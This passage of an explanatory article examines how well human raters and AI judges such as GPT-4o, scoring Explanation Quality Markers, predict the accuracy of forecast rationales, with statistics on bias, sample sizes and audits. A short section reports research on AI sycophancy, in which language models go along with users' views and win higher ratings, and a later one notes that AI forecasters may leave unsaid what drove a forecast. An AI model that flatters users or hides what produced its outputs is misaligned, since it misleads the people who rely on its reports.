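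The problem was how much weight raters gave each feature. The researchers analyzed length and 50 reasoning patterns together to estimate how much each contributed to ratings when the others stayed the same, then did the same for accuracy. The two sets of estimates correlated at only .06.

Length had the largest weight in the ratings and a small negative weight in accuracy. Reliance on facts also had a large weight in the ratings but added little to accuracy once the other patterns were included. Extreme confidence, such as stating that an event "will" happen, had almost no weight in the ratings but had the largest weight in accuracy, and that weight was negative.

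Suppose one forecaster writes 300 words of accurate facts about X's mines, ministers and customers and concludes that X will certainly restrict exports. Another writes 60 words giving the base rate, one reason to go above it and one reason not to go far above it. Judging by these weights, the ACE raters would probably have preferred the longer text, although the shorter one has fewer of the features associated with bad forecasts.

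This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the raters were scoring how useful the text was, and a long text full of facts can be useful to someone who has to make their own forecast. It would be a mistake, though, to treat their ratings as predictions of accuracy. Length may also have reflected a kind of thoroughness that the AI-scored patterns missed, since each pattern had only three possible scores.

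The ACE raters also did not see the stated probabilities, so they could not check whether each rationale agreed with its probability. In the full tournament data, this agreement was the pattern with the largest positive weight for forecast-level accuracy.

Length predicted a forecaster's overall accuracy slightly better than it predicted the accuracy of a single forecast. Across forecasters, the correlation was .24, perhaps because people who write more also do more research. A language model can write at any length without doing more research, so length probably doesn't help raters judge the accuracy of AI-written forecasts.

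A randomised experiment within ACE suggests that people can learn to write what raters like without becoming better forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers trained in probability with 199 untrained newcomers. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29, and relied more on statistics and facts. Over three seasons, the two groups' accuracy was almost identical. The trained group did better in the first season by about a third of a standard deviation, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Nobody compared the two groups' ratings, so we can only infer that raters would have preferred the trained group's texts.

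### A second set of ratings, with better results

Karvetski and colleagues also analysed Team Dynamics, a later experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which ratings of single rationales did much better than they had in ACE.

In that experiment, 3,143 people answered 24 questions that resolved in the summer of 2025. They forecast quantities instead of giving the probability of an event. For each question, they gave a middle estimate, a lower value and a higher value. They thought the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below the lower value and a 75% chance of falling below the higher one. They wrote their rationales before any contact with a team. Later, participants rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5 for helpfulness in updating their own forecasts.

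The scoring rule penalises each of the three values for its distance from the outcome. It multiplies that distance by the value's percentage if the outcome is above the value, and by 100% minus that percentage if the outcome is below it.

Suppose a forecaster gives $90, $100 and $130 for the price of a tonne of Y, and the price turns out to be $120. The penalties are 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, 0.5 × 20 = 10 and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which average about 6.7. Since a penalty in dollars can't be compared with one in degrees or votes, the researchers ranked the forecasts within each question from 0 (least accurate) to 1 (most accurate).

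The analysis covered 42,809 rationales with at least ten words and three ratings. Helpfulness correlated with forecast-level accuracy at .19, nearly three times the ACE figure. Among the 2,221 forecasters with at least ten such rationales, the forecaster-level correlation was .33.

The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-rated of two forecasts, or forecasters, is also the more accurate. The conversion assumes that ratings and accuracy both follow bell curves, so it is only a rough guide.

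| Ratings | What they predict | Number | Correlation with accuracy | Chance that the higher-rated is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, usefulness and checklist | Single forecasts | 5,190 | .07 | 52% |
| Team Dynamics, helpfulness | Single forecasts | 42,809 | .19 | 56% |
| ACE, usefulness and checklist | Forecasters | 141 | .40 | 63% |
| Team Dynamics, helpfulness | Forecasters | 2,221 | .33 | 61% |

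The Team Dynamics ratings were also informative over the whole range. Accuracy rose with the ratings by 0.07, on the scale from 0 to 1, within the lowest-rated third of rationales, and by 0.03 within each of the other two thirds. These raters could therefore help somewhat in choosing between two good rationales, while the ACE raters could not.

### Why the two sets of ratings might differ

The raters in Team Dynamics don't seem to have had very different tastes from the raters in ACE. A model trained to imitate the ACE ratings predicted the Team Dynamics ratings with a correlation of .54. Length was again the strongest single predictor of the raters' scores, with a correlation of .53, followed by reliance on facts at .43, so indifference to length doesn't explain why the newer ratings were more accurate.

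The comparison can't settle whether to hire practised forecasters or lay raters, because it is unclear how practised the Team Dynamics raters were. The ACE raters were experienced forecasters who had trained with the checklist and had already answered the same questions. The Team Dynamics raters had also made forecasts of their own, but Karvetski and colleagues describe them only as participants in the study. If most were beginners, the results would suggest that experience doesn't make people better at rating rationales, and that training with a checklist may even lead them to favour rationales that follow it. If many were skilled, the results would suggest neither.

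The wording of the form may have mattered more. The question "How helpful was this for updating your forecast?" covers one thing, which the rater has just had to think about. The ACE form mixed usefulness with the use of recommended practices, so a rater who learned nothing from a text could still give it a high score for displaying those practices.

Raters in the newer study may also have had a better idea of what the forecast was. A rationale about a quantity often contains a number, such as last month's price, that shows roughly what the writer expects. Raters could then mark down estimates that looked far too high or too low. Raters who did this would really be able to spot bad forecasts, but more because they had a sensible estimate of their own than because they judged the reasoning well.

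Outcomes in Team Dynamics were probably also less noisy. A price of $120 shows that an estimate of $115 was close and one of $60 was not, while a yes-or-no outcome can't show whether 60% or 80% was the better estimate. Less noise should raise every correlation with accuracy. Yet the correlation for AI-scored markers fell from .23 in the rated ACE rationales to .16 in Team Dynamics. Some loss was likely because the markers' weights were fitted to ACE, but the drop is a reason to doubt that less noise explains all of the raters' improvement.

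The choice of texts could have made the ACE raters' task harder. Writers had put forward their own rationales as useful, and the rated ones averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main ACE sample. This selection may have removed many careless rationales, which are the ones raters are best at spotting. But the rated forecasts were no more accurate than the others, so the selection can't have removed many bad forecasts.

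At the forecaster level, the difference between .40 and .33 may be due to chance, since it is well within the margin of error for 141 people.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having practised forecasters and lay raters judge the same rationales, with half of each group randomly assigned the helpfulness question and the other half the checklist. Until someone runs it, it is reasonable to expect a forecast-level correlation of around .07 to .19 for a new panel, with no strong reason to favour either end of that range.

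### How many forecasts a test needs

Correlations this small are easy to miss. A standard approximation for the number of forecasts needed is:

number of forecasts = 7.85 / r²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size r if it exists.

| Correlation to detect | Example | Number needed |
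|---|---|---|
| .07 | ACE ratings of single forecasts | about 1,600 forecasts |
| .13 | Past accuracy as a guide to single forecasts | about 460 forecasts |
| .19 | Team Dynamics ratings of single forecasts | about 220 forecasts |
| .33 | Team Dynamics ratings of forecasters | about 70 forecasters |
| .40 | ACE ratings of forecasters | about 50 forecasters |

An organisation that tests its raters on 50 forecasts can reliably detect only correlations of about .40 or higher, which would be extraordinary for single forecasts. It therefore learns almost nothing about its raters from finding no correlation, and if it does find one of .40, the most likely reason is luck.

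The lower numbers for forecasters don't help much with comparing AI models, because each model counts as one forecaster. With six models, the correlation between average rating and average accuracy has to exceed .81 to be significant at the 5% level, however many forecasts each model makes.

The formula also assumes that every forecast is a separate piece of evidence. Forecasts on the same question share an outcome, so if X surprises everyone, all the rationales that pointed the wrong way fail together. A rough correction is to divide the number of forecasts by

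1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of forecasts per question and *ρ* (rho) is how alike the results on one question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is .05, then 1,600 forecasts spread over 100 questions are worth about 910 separate ones. The same 1,600 forecasts on only 10 questions are worth about 180, too few to detect even a correlation of .19. It is better to have many questions with a few forecasts each than the reverse.

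This matters for the published results too. The 42,809 rationales in Team Dynamics concern only 24 questions. If *ρ* were .05, they would carry about as much information as 475 separate forecasts, and the true correlation could be anywhere from .10 to .28. The ACE rationales cover 87 questions, and with the same *ρ* their true correlation could be anywhere from .02 to .12. The value of .05 is only an illustration, but the two true correlations could be much closer together than the published .07 and .19.

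Comparing two panels takes more data than testing one. If the panels rated different texts, an organisation would need about 1,100 forecasts per panel to tell a correlation of .19 from one of .07. It would need fewer if both panels rated the same texts, because luck in the outcomes would then affect both in much the same way.

Before crediting a correlation to the raters' judgement, the organisation should check two simpler explanations. One is the length of the rationale, which it can test by seeing whether the correlation holds among rationales of similar length. The other is the forecast's distance from the crowd's. When the crowd's probability is right, a forecast that differs from it loses, on average, the square of the difference (0.2 squared in the election example, hence the −0.04). Raters who mark down anything unusual will therefore seem to have good judgement whenever the crowd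 is well informed, even if they never consider the reasoning. To test for this, the organisation can compare forecasts that are equally far from the crowd's and see whether the better-rated ones still do better.

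## Checking for the pull of confidence, detail and agreement

Real texts usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing rationales of similar length doesn't fully isolate the effect of length. The ACE raters favoured long rationales, for example, but people who write more may also have done more research. To measure the effect of one feature, researchers write two versions of a text that differ only in that feature and compare people's reactions. An organisation can test its own raters the same way.

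### Added detail

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more likely. "X will restrict exports of Y after a miners' strike" can't be more likely than "X will restrict exports of Y", because the second prediction also comes true if X restricts exports without a strike. People who judge the more detailed prediction more likely commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension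 together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

The gap was smaller for other predictions. Estimates averaged 0.22% for a 30% drop in US oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

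Tversky and Kahneman think that people naturally estimate how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred, then don't allow enough for the chance that the cause won't occur. Another of their experiments, about men picked at random from a health survey, supports this. When they asked about one man, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead combined one man's heart attack with a different man being over 55, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. A plausible causal link between details therefore seems to matter more than the number of details.

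Gigerenzer (1991), the best-known critic of this research, argued that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. In another version of the health survey, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. Raters of forecasts can't use this method as easily, because the mineral Y question concerns one country in one year, but they could imagine 100 countries in X's position.

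The Istanbul result also has a more charitable explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning Poland may have made the second group consider a possible cause of a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. In that case, 0.47% could have been a sensible estimate and 0.14% too low.

This explanation doesn't work when people see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85%. Some might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. But when they asked another group about a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the feminist bank teller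 as more likely.

Valuing detail is often reasonable, because a named route to an outcome can be new information and a specific claim is easier to check. People also tend to have more confidence in more precise numbers. Zhang and Schwarz (2011) explain this by the norms of conversation, in which listeners expect speakers to be only as precise as their knowledge allows. An official who says that X has 31 mines has probably counted them, while one who says "about 30" may be guessing. But a language model can write "31.4%" as easily as "about 30%", so readers can infer little about its evidence from the precision of its numbers.

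### Confident wording and extreme probabilities

Yates and colleagues (1996) hypothesized in *Good probabilistic forecasters* that people prefer forecasters who give extreme probabilities. Keren and Teigen (2001) similarly argued that laypeople prefer more definite predictions, such as 90% over 70%.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated: for example, about 70% of the stocks given a 70% chance of rising did rise. The other was overconfident, giving probabilities that were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also judged how much the advisers knew partly by how confident they were, an inference psychologists call the confidence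 heuristic.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, replied that people dislike unsure advisers but don't necessarily dislike uncertain advice. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people predicted uncertain events, mostly the results of basketball and baseball games, after receiving advice. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an economist who produces population projections, quotes the results for different wordings:

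| Advice | How participants rated it |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Better than a flat prediction that the Cubs will win |
| "I am 57% confident that" they will win | About the same as the flat prediction |
| They "will probably win" | Worse than the flat prediction |
| "I am not sure but", followed by the advice | Worse than the same advice from a confident adviser |

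When they had to choose, more than 80% of participants picked an adviser who gave approximate probabilities over one who gave flat predictions.

These findings are compatible with Price and Stone's, because Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones, while Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with unqualified predictions. Gaertig and Simmons's participants also liked uncertain advice more when it gave a higher probability. The same rater could therefore prefer "90%" to "70%", distrust a claim of complete certainty, and give a lower rating to a 70% forecast that begins with "I'm not sure".

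Adding a range to a best guess doesn't seem to make people much less likely to follow advice either. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Some participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people followed the advice at least slightly more often when it included a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

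Rude (2023) suggests that people find precise predictions more credible when a matter seems knowable and ranges more credible when it seems random. A rater who thinks X's ministers have already decided whether to restrict exports might therefore expect a precise forecast, while one who thinks the decision depends on next year's prices might prefer a range.

### Confidence and length in AI-written explanations

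*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied confidence and length separately. Three early language models answered multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each model then explained the same answer in nine styles, combining three degrees of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. Typical long explanations had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and a degree of confidence. The 179 participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

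People trusted answers more when the explanation sounded more confident or was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have assigned the higher probability to the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% could easily be due to chance.

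Other studies have found weaker effects of length or explanation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of an AI assistant's answers did not predict how much it persuaded people. However, the experiment was designed to vary warmth and personal context, and the personalised answers were only 21 words longer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations did not affect people's confidence in decisions they made with an AI's advice. The AI's certainty had a small effect, with average confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not.

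*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that 304 people changed their beliefs most after reading detailed answers with a moderately confident tone. Very confident answers also shifted beliefs but led fewer people to change sides. The detailed answers contained more facts, statistics and citations, so some of their effect may have been a reasonable response to evidence. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that length alone can raise trust, because the extra words did not help people judge the answers.

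Readers can reasonably rely on confidence when it varies with the writer's knowledge. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the probabilities that models assigned internally to their answers were a useful guide to their reliability. Given a right and a wrong answer, someone using those probabilities would pick the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 59% to 60%. Their judgements were more accurate when the analysis included only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

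Even without such matching, tone may say something about accuracy. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people perceived an AI's genuine answers as more confident than its hallucinations. In the ACE tournament, though, extreme confidence was associated with worse forecasts. An organisation therefore has to check outcomes to see whether the more confident texts among those it is rating are more or less accurate.

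### Agreement with what the rater already thinks

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user's views, suggests that people rate text more highly when it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, in which participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than non-sycophantic ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people also rated sycophantic models as less biased, so raters may not notice that agreement is affecting them.

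Much of this research concerns people's own conduct, such as their part in a quarrel, and people like to hear that they behaved well. Agreement will probably sway someone less if they have no stake in the subject, such as X's export policy. Agreement is also hard to separate from tone. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for instance, includes one set of instructions that calls for an AI assistant to be warm, confident and validating, and another that requires it to make the user feel validated and never contradict them. People who prefer such an assistant may be responding partly to its manner.

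It isn't always a mistake to be suspicious of a surprising conclusion. Suppose 80% of the rationales a panel sees are sound. On questions like the one about mineral Y, 10% of sound rationales and 40% of unsound ones end above 60%. Before reading a rationale that ends at 70%, a rater should reason as follows:

chance that it is sound = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%

The conclusion alone has lowered the chance from 80% to 50%, which is a good reason to read the text more carefully. But the score for reasoning should depend on what the rater then finds. If the 70% rests on job advertisements that did precede two earlier restrictions, the rater shouldn't deduct marks for an unexpected conclusion. The rater should express any remaining doubt in their own probability instead.

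### An audit with matched pairs

To test whether confident wording sways its panel, an organisation can take 100 rationales of the kind the panel normally rates and write a second version of each that sounds more or less confident. One version might say, "It seems that the draft law makes a restriction more likely", and the other, "Clearly, the draft law makes a restriction more likely." Both keep the same evidence and 30% forecast. A subject expert who doesn't know the purpose of the test should confirm that the reasoning is equal.

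Each of 100 raters then sees a different pair, in random order, and chooses the version whose reasoning better supports the stated probability. If confident wording had no effect, about 50 would choose the confident version. Suppose 68 do:

z = (68 − 50) / √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 18 / 5 = 3.6

The z score is how many standard deviations the observed number is from the expected number. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3 times in 10,000. The true share of raters who would prefer the confident version is probably between 59% and 77%.

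The calculation assumes 100 separate raters. If ten raters judge ten pairs each, one person with a strong preference for confidence can affect ten results. The correction for forecasts that share a question also applies here. If the similarity between one rater's choices is 0.1, the 100 choices count as about 53 independent ones, and z falls to 2.6.

Smaller effects need more raters. For an 80% chance of detecting a preference, the number is roughly:

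number of raters = 7.85 × 0.25 / (share − 0.5)²

This gives about 200 raters if the true share is 60% and about 800 if it is 55%.

The second version can add detail by including true but irrelevant facts, such as the number of pages in the draft law, or add length by repeating points in different words. An organisation should change only one of these at a time, or it won't know which one raters are responding to.

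Testing for the pull of agreement requires a different design, because changing a forecast's conclusion also changes what the evidence has to support. The organisation can write two mirrored rationales about an invented country, one reaching 70% and the other 30% from equally strong evidence. It first asks raters which outcome they expect from a general description of the country, then recruits 50 who expect a restriction and 50 who don't. If 34 in each group prefer the rationale that matches their expectation, the total is again 68 out of 100. If one rationale is better written, the number of matching choices will rise in one group and fall by about as much in the other, so the total should hardly change.

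The audit should also include pairs in which the reasoning differs. Suppose another 100 raters compare a complete rationale with one of the same tone and length that leaves out the base rate. If only 60 prefer the complete one, confident wording affects this panel more than a missing base rate does.

Comparing two texts directly can reveal differences that separate scores miss. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written legal texts designed to have three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two texts directly, they picked the one intended to be better 67% of the time, but their rubric scores put the texts in the intended order only 54% of the time. The direct comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

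Asking raters to choose between two versions shows whether they prefer one, but not how much that preference changes ordinary scores. To measure that, half of the raters can score one version on the usual scale while the other half score the other. This is also closer to normal rating, in which raters see only one version. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 raters in each half. The same tests work for AI judges, which have some of the same biases.

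### Remedies for human raters

Choosing more expert raters probably won't be enough to remove the pull of detail. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank possible symptoms by probability, and on average 91% ranked a combination of two symptoms above the less likely symptom alone. Graduate students with statistical training made fewer errors on the Linda problem when they could compare the two statements directly. But training made little difference when people saw only one statement, and raters normally see only one version of a rationale.

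The main alternatives change what raters see or what they have to do:

| Remedy | Which pull it should reduce | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the probability | Agreement, extreme numbers | Raters can't judge whether the reasoning fits the number |
| Equalise length | Padding | Editing may remove real evidence |
| Standardise expressions of certainty | Confident tone | Readers lose a useful signal if the writer's tone was informative |
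| Show an opposing case | Agreement, one-sided stories | A weak opposing case makes the original look stronger |
| Ask for the probability of each part | Added detail | Each text takes longer to rate |

Asking raters to estimate the parts of a scenario before the whole is the check with the best evidence. In the health survey, the share of students who made the conjunction error fell from 65% to 31% when they first had to estimate how many men were over 55, and to 11% when they also gave all their answers as numbers out of 100. For a scenario in which a strike leads to an export ban, a rater could first estimate the chance of a strike, then the chance of a ban if the strike happens. If these are 20% and 50%, the whole scenario has a 10% chance.

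An editor can easily standardise the wording by deleting phrases like "clearly" and "I'm not sure" while keeping the stated probability and any range around it. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that raters won't judge the writer more harshly for including these numbers. If the writer is an AI model with a reliable internal measure of confidence, it would be better to match the wording to that measure, as in Steyvers and colleagues' analysis, than to delete such phrases.

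Hiding the probability until raters have given a first score has limited benefit, because the text often reveals the conclusion. A word limit is a simple way to equalise length, but it can be unfair to a writer who has several good reasons to present. Editors should cut repetition first, and a subject expert should check that they haven't removed anything important.

An opposing case should have about the same length, tone and strength as the original, and half the raters should read it first. For the 70% forecast about mineral Y, it could point out how often X's customs agency hired inspectors and no restriction followed. A rater who already doubted the forecast should also see a case for it, since another argument against it would only add to the pull of agreement. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether showing raters an opposing case improves their ratings of forecasts, so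 an organisation that adopts the practice should measure its effect.

The organisation can test the remedy by repeating the audit with and without it. If 68 of 100 raters prefer the confident version without the remedy and 57 of another 100 prefer it with the remedy, the improvement could easily be luck (z = 1.6). Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 300 raters in each condition. The organisation should also repeat the pairs in which one rationale lacks a base rate. If raters choose the complete rationale less often than before, the remedy has made them less sensitive to sound reasoning as well as to confident wording.

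## Using an AI model as the rater

Human panels are too slow to rate everything a model writes, but an AI judge is fast enough. GPT-4o scored all 55,463 rationales in the ACE data for about $400, or 0.7 cents each. One person reading a rationale a minute would need more than 900 hours.

An organisation can ask the AI judge for an overall verdict, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how well the reasoning supports the stated probability. The score then depends on hidden weights that the model gives to different qualities. The organisation can instead ask whether the text contains particular patterns of reasoning, such as a base rate or a one-sided use of evidence. The model then only has to find the patterns, and the organisation can use resolved forecasts to work out how much each one should count. This could avoid the main mistake of the ACE raters, who mostly liked the right features but gave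 too much weight to length and too little to overconfidence.

### How Explanation Quality Markers work

Explanation Quality Markers are the best-tested example of marking patterns. Karvetski and colleagues defined sixty patterns, drawing on research into judgement and on practices taught in forecasting tournaments. For most patterns, they also predicted whether the pattern would appear with better or worse forecasts. They fixed the list before scoring the full data, so they couldn't choose patterns to suit the results.

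GPT-4o then received a single prompt with the forecasting question, the rules for resolving it, the date, the stated probability, the rationale and all sixty definitions. It scored each pattern 0 (no evidence), 1 (some evidence, but incomplete or mixed) or 2 (clear evidence).

GPT-4o needed to score the patterns together. When the researchers gave it one pattern at a time on a sample of 500 rationales, it reported clear evidence in 497 that the rationale and the forecast were misaligned. It reported this far less often when given the whole list, perhaps because it could compare misalignment with the opposite pattern, alignment. An organisation that has an AI judge score criteria one by one should therefore check how often it gives each score before relying on the results.

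Ten patterns appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, and the researchers dropped them. To combine the other fifty into one number, they used LASSO, a form of regression. Ordinary regression looks for the weights that best predict accuracy, but with fifty patterns it also gives weight to coincidences in the data. LASSO adds a charge for every weight it uses and makes this total as small as possible:

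average squared error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the weights)

The larger λ (lambda) is, the more a pattern has to improve the predictions to get a nonzero weight. In the formula for single forecasts, 19 of the 50 patterns had nonzero weights.

The researchers tested the formula on forecasts it had not been fitted to. They divided the 368 questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four, predicted accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been held out once. Dividing the data by question matters because, if rationales about the same election appeared in both the fitting and test data, the weights could reflect how well confident texts did on that election, and the formula would appear to work more generally than it does.

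### Five markers applied to mineral Y

The table shows scores for the three invented answers about mineral Y on five of the markers. The weights are those published for single forecasts, but the scores are guesses at what a careful judge would give.

| Marker | Weight | Original (30%) | Rewrite (30%) | Job advertisements (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align: the number matches the outcome and degree of doubt in the text | +0.023 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
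| Extreme Confidence: the text says the event "will" or "will not" happen | −0.019 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Confirmation Bias: the text supports one outcome and ignores evidence for others | −0.010 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Timing: the time left affects the forecast | +0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical Reasoning: past cases or data inform the forecast | +0.001 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The rewrite gets 0 for alignment because its tense scene and confident officials suggest that a restriction is likely, but its forecast is 30%. The job-advertisement answer gets 1 for confirmation bias because it doesn't address how often the customs agency hired inspectors and no restriction followed.

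Each weight applies to a change of one standard deviation in a marker's score. If the standard deviation were 0.5 for all five markers (an invented figure), a one-point change in a score would change the total by twice the marker's weight. The totals would be about 0.10 for the original, −0.08 for the rewrite and 0.08 for the job-advertisement answer. Only the gaps between these totals matter. The invented rater found the job-advertisement answer the least convincing of the three, but its total is almost as high as the original's.

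Base rates may be useful despite the tiny weight for statistical reasoning. LASSO gives little weight to a pattern that adds little beyond the other patterns in the formula, and rationales with a base rate may already score high on alignment or low on bias.

The markers also miss a factual error here. According to the original, a draft licensing law makes a restriction more likely, but the mining lawyer knows this is wrong. None of the sixty patterns measures whether a claim is true. The Fact Based marker gives credit for verifiable details, so a false statement with precise details can score as well as a true one.

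### How well the markers predict accuracy

Across the full ACE data, the markers' combined score correlated at .19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at .51 with the accuracy of individual forecasters. By the same rough conversion as for the human ratings, the higher-scoring of two forecasts would be more accurate about 56% of the time, and the higher-scoring of two forecasters about 67% of the time. Scores from older software that counts kinds of words and phrases had correlations of only .06 and .39.

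Of the 23 patterns that were clearly related to forecast-level accuracy, 21 pointed in the direction the researchers had predicted, as did 34 of 36 at the forecaster level. This makes it less likely that the formula relies on chance correlations in the data.

The next table compares the markers with people's ratings of the same rationales. For the rated ACE rationales, which come from the tournament's last season, Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights only on the first three seasons. For Team Dynamics, they used the ACE weights unchanged.

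| Data | Markers, single forecasts | People, single forecasts | Markers, forecasters | People, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ACE rationales | .19 | not rated | .51 | not rated |
| Rated ACE rationales | .23 | .07 | .50 | .40 |
| Team Dynamics | .16 | .19 | .46 | .33 |

The markers did better in three of the four comparisons, but the difference between .50 and .40 could be due to chance. In Team Dynamics, people judged single forecasts slightly better than the markers did. That difference was statistically significant, but it is less certain than that suggests because the rationales concern so few questions.

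The large gap on the rated ACE forecasts also slightly overstates the markers' advantage, because GPT-4o saw the stated probabilities and the ACE raters didn't. In addition, the markers' weights had been fitted to outcomes, while the raters got no feedback on their ratings based on outcomes. The markers were compared with people and older software, not with an overall score from GPT-4o, so simply asking the model for a score might have worked as well.

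Human ratings and marker scores seem to capture partly different things, since they correlated at only .17 in ACE and .26 in Team Dynamics. These correlations imply that combining the two with the best possible weights would give a forecast-level correlation of about .22 in Team Dynamics, compared with .19 for human ratings alone. In ACE, adding human ratings to the markers would have gained almost nothing.

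### Why weak forecasts are easier to spot

When the researchers sorted all the ACE forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, while the third-lowest did worse by only 0.04. Above that, accuracy rose only slightly with marker score, by 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three.

Part of the reason is that a bad forecast can lose to the crowd by much more than a good one can beat it. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen. The crowd's Brier score is 0.01, so a perfect forecast beats it by only 0.01, while a forecast of 70% loses to it by 0.48.

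That can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened in Team Dynamics, where the researchers ranked forecasts evenly from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.07 within the lowest third of marker scores and by 0.01 within each of the other thirds. A more likely reason is that many mistakes are visible in the text, such as a number that contradicts the argument, while an excellent forecast often depends on a fact or a sense of proportion that a reader can't verify there. For example, two rationales can both give a base rate and weigh the opposing evidence, but the better forecast may belong to the person who chose the better base rate.

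AI judges show a similar imbalance when they score news summaries, a very different task. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two models during scoring. They looked for components that were active mainly on summaries experts had rated well, or mainly on those experts had rated badly. In seven of eight comparisons, more components responded to bad summaries than to good ones.

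The imbalance limits how much the markers can improve a group forecast. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty with the best marker scores. This hardly improved the median, because most extreme forecasts already have little effect on it. Choosing people by their average marker score, or by their past accuracy, helped more.

Past accuracy remains the better guide to a forecaster. Forecasters' accuracy correlated at .70 from one season to the next and at .55 with the markers, because a track record reflects factors the markers miss, including knowledge forecasters never write down and how often they update. For single forecasts, the markers did better, with a correlation of .16 against .13 for past accuracy. The markers are therefore most useful for newcomers, or for deciding which texts need a second look. If an AI model has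 already answered hundreds of resolved questions, an organisation should use that track record.

### Whether the markers work on AI-written rationales

People wrote all the rationales in these tests, and the mineral Y answers show why this matters. The markers put the original 0.18 ahead of the rewrite, yet both give a 30% chance and will receive the same Brier score. A human forecaster who writes a muddled rationale has often chosen the number badly too. A language model can produce the same 30% in either style, so its text may be a much weaker sign of how good the number is.

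AI-written rationales may also leave out what produced the forecast. People do this too, but fluent models can do it without the usual signs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a way to look for such omissions. An AI judge records whether a model's reasoning mentions a given piece of evidence and, if so, whether the reasoning accepts, weighs or rejects that evidence. Researchers can then compare this record with signs of what affected the forecast.

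The nearest thing to a test on AI-written forecasts comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast events from prediction markets. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score the models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how well that evidence was combined, whether the forecast followed from the reasoning, and the treatment of uncertainty. GPT-5 averaged 3.88, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.41, and Llama 4 Scout came last with 2.68.

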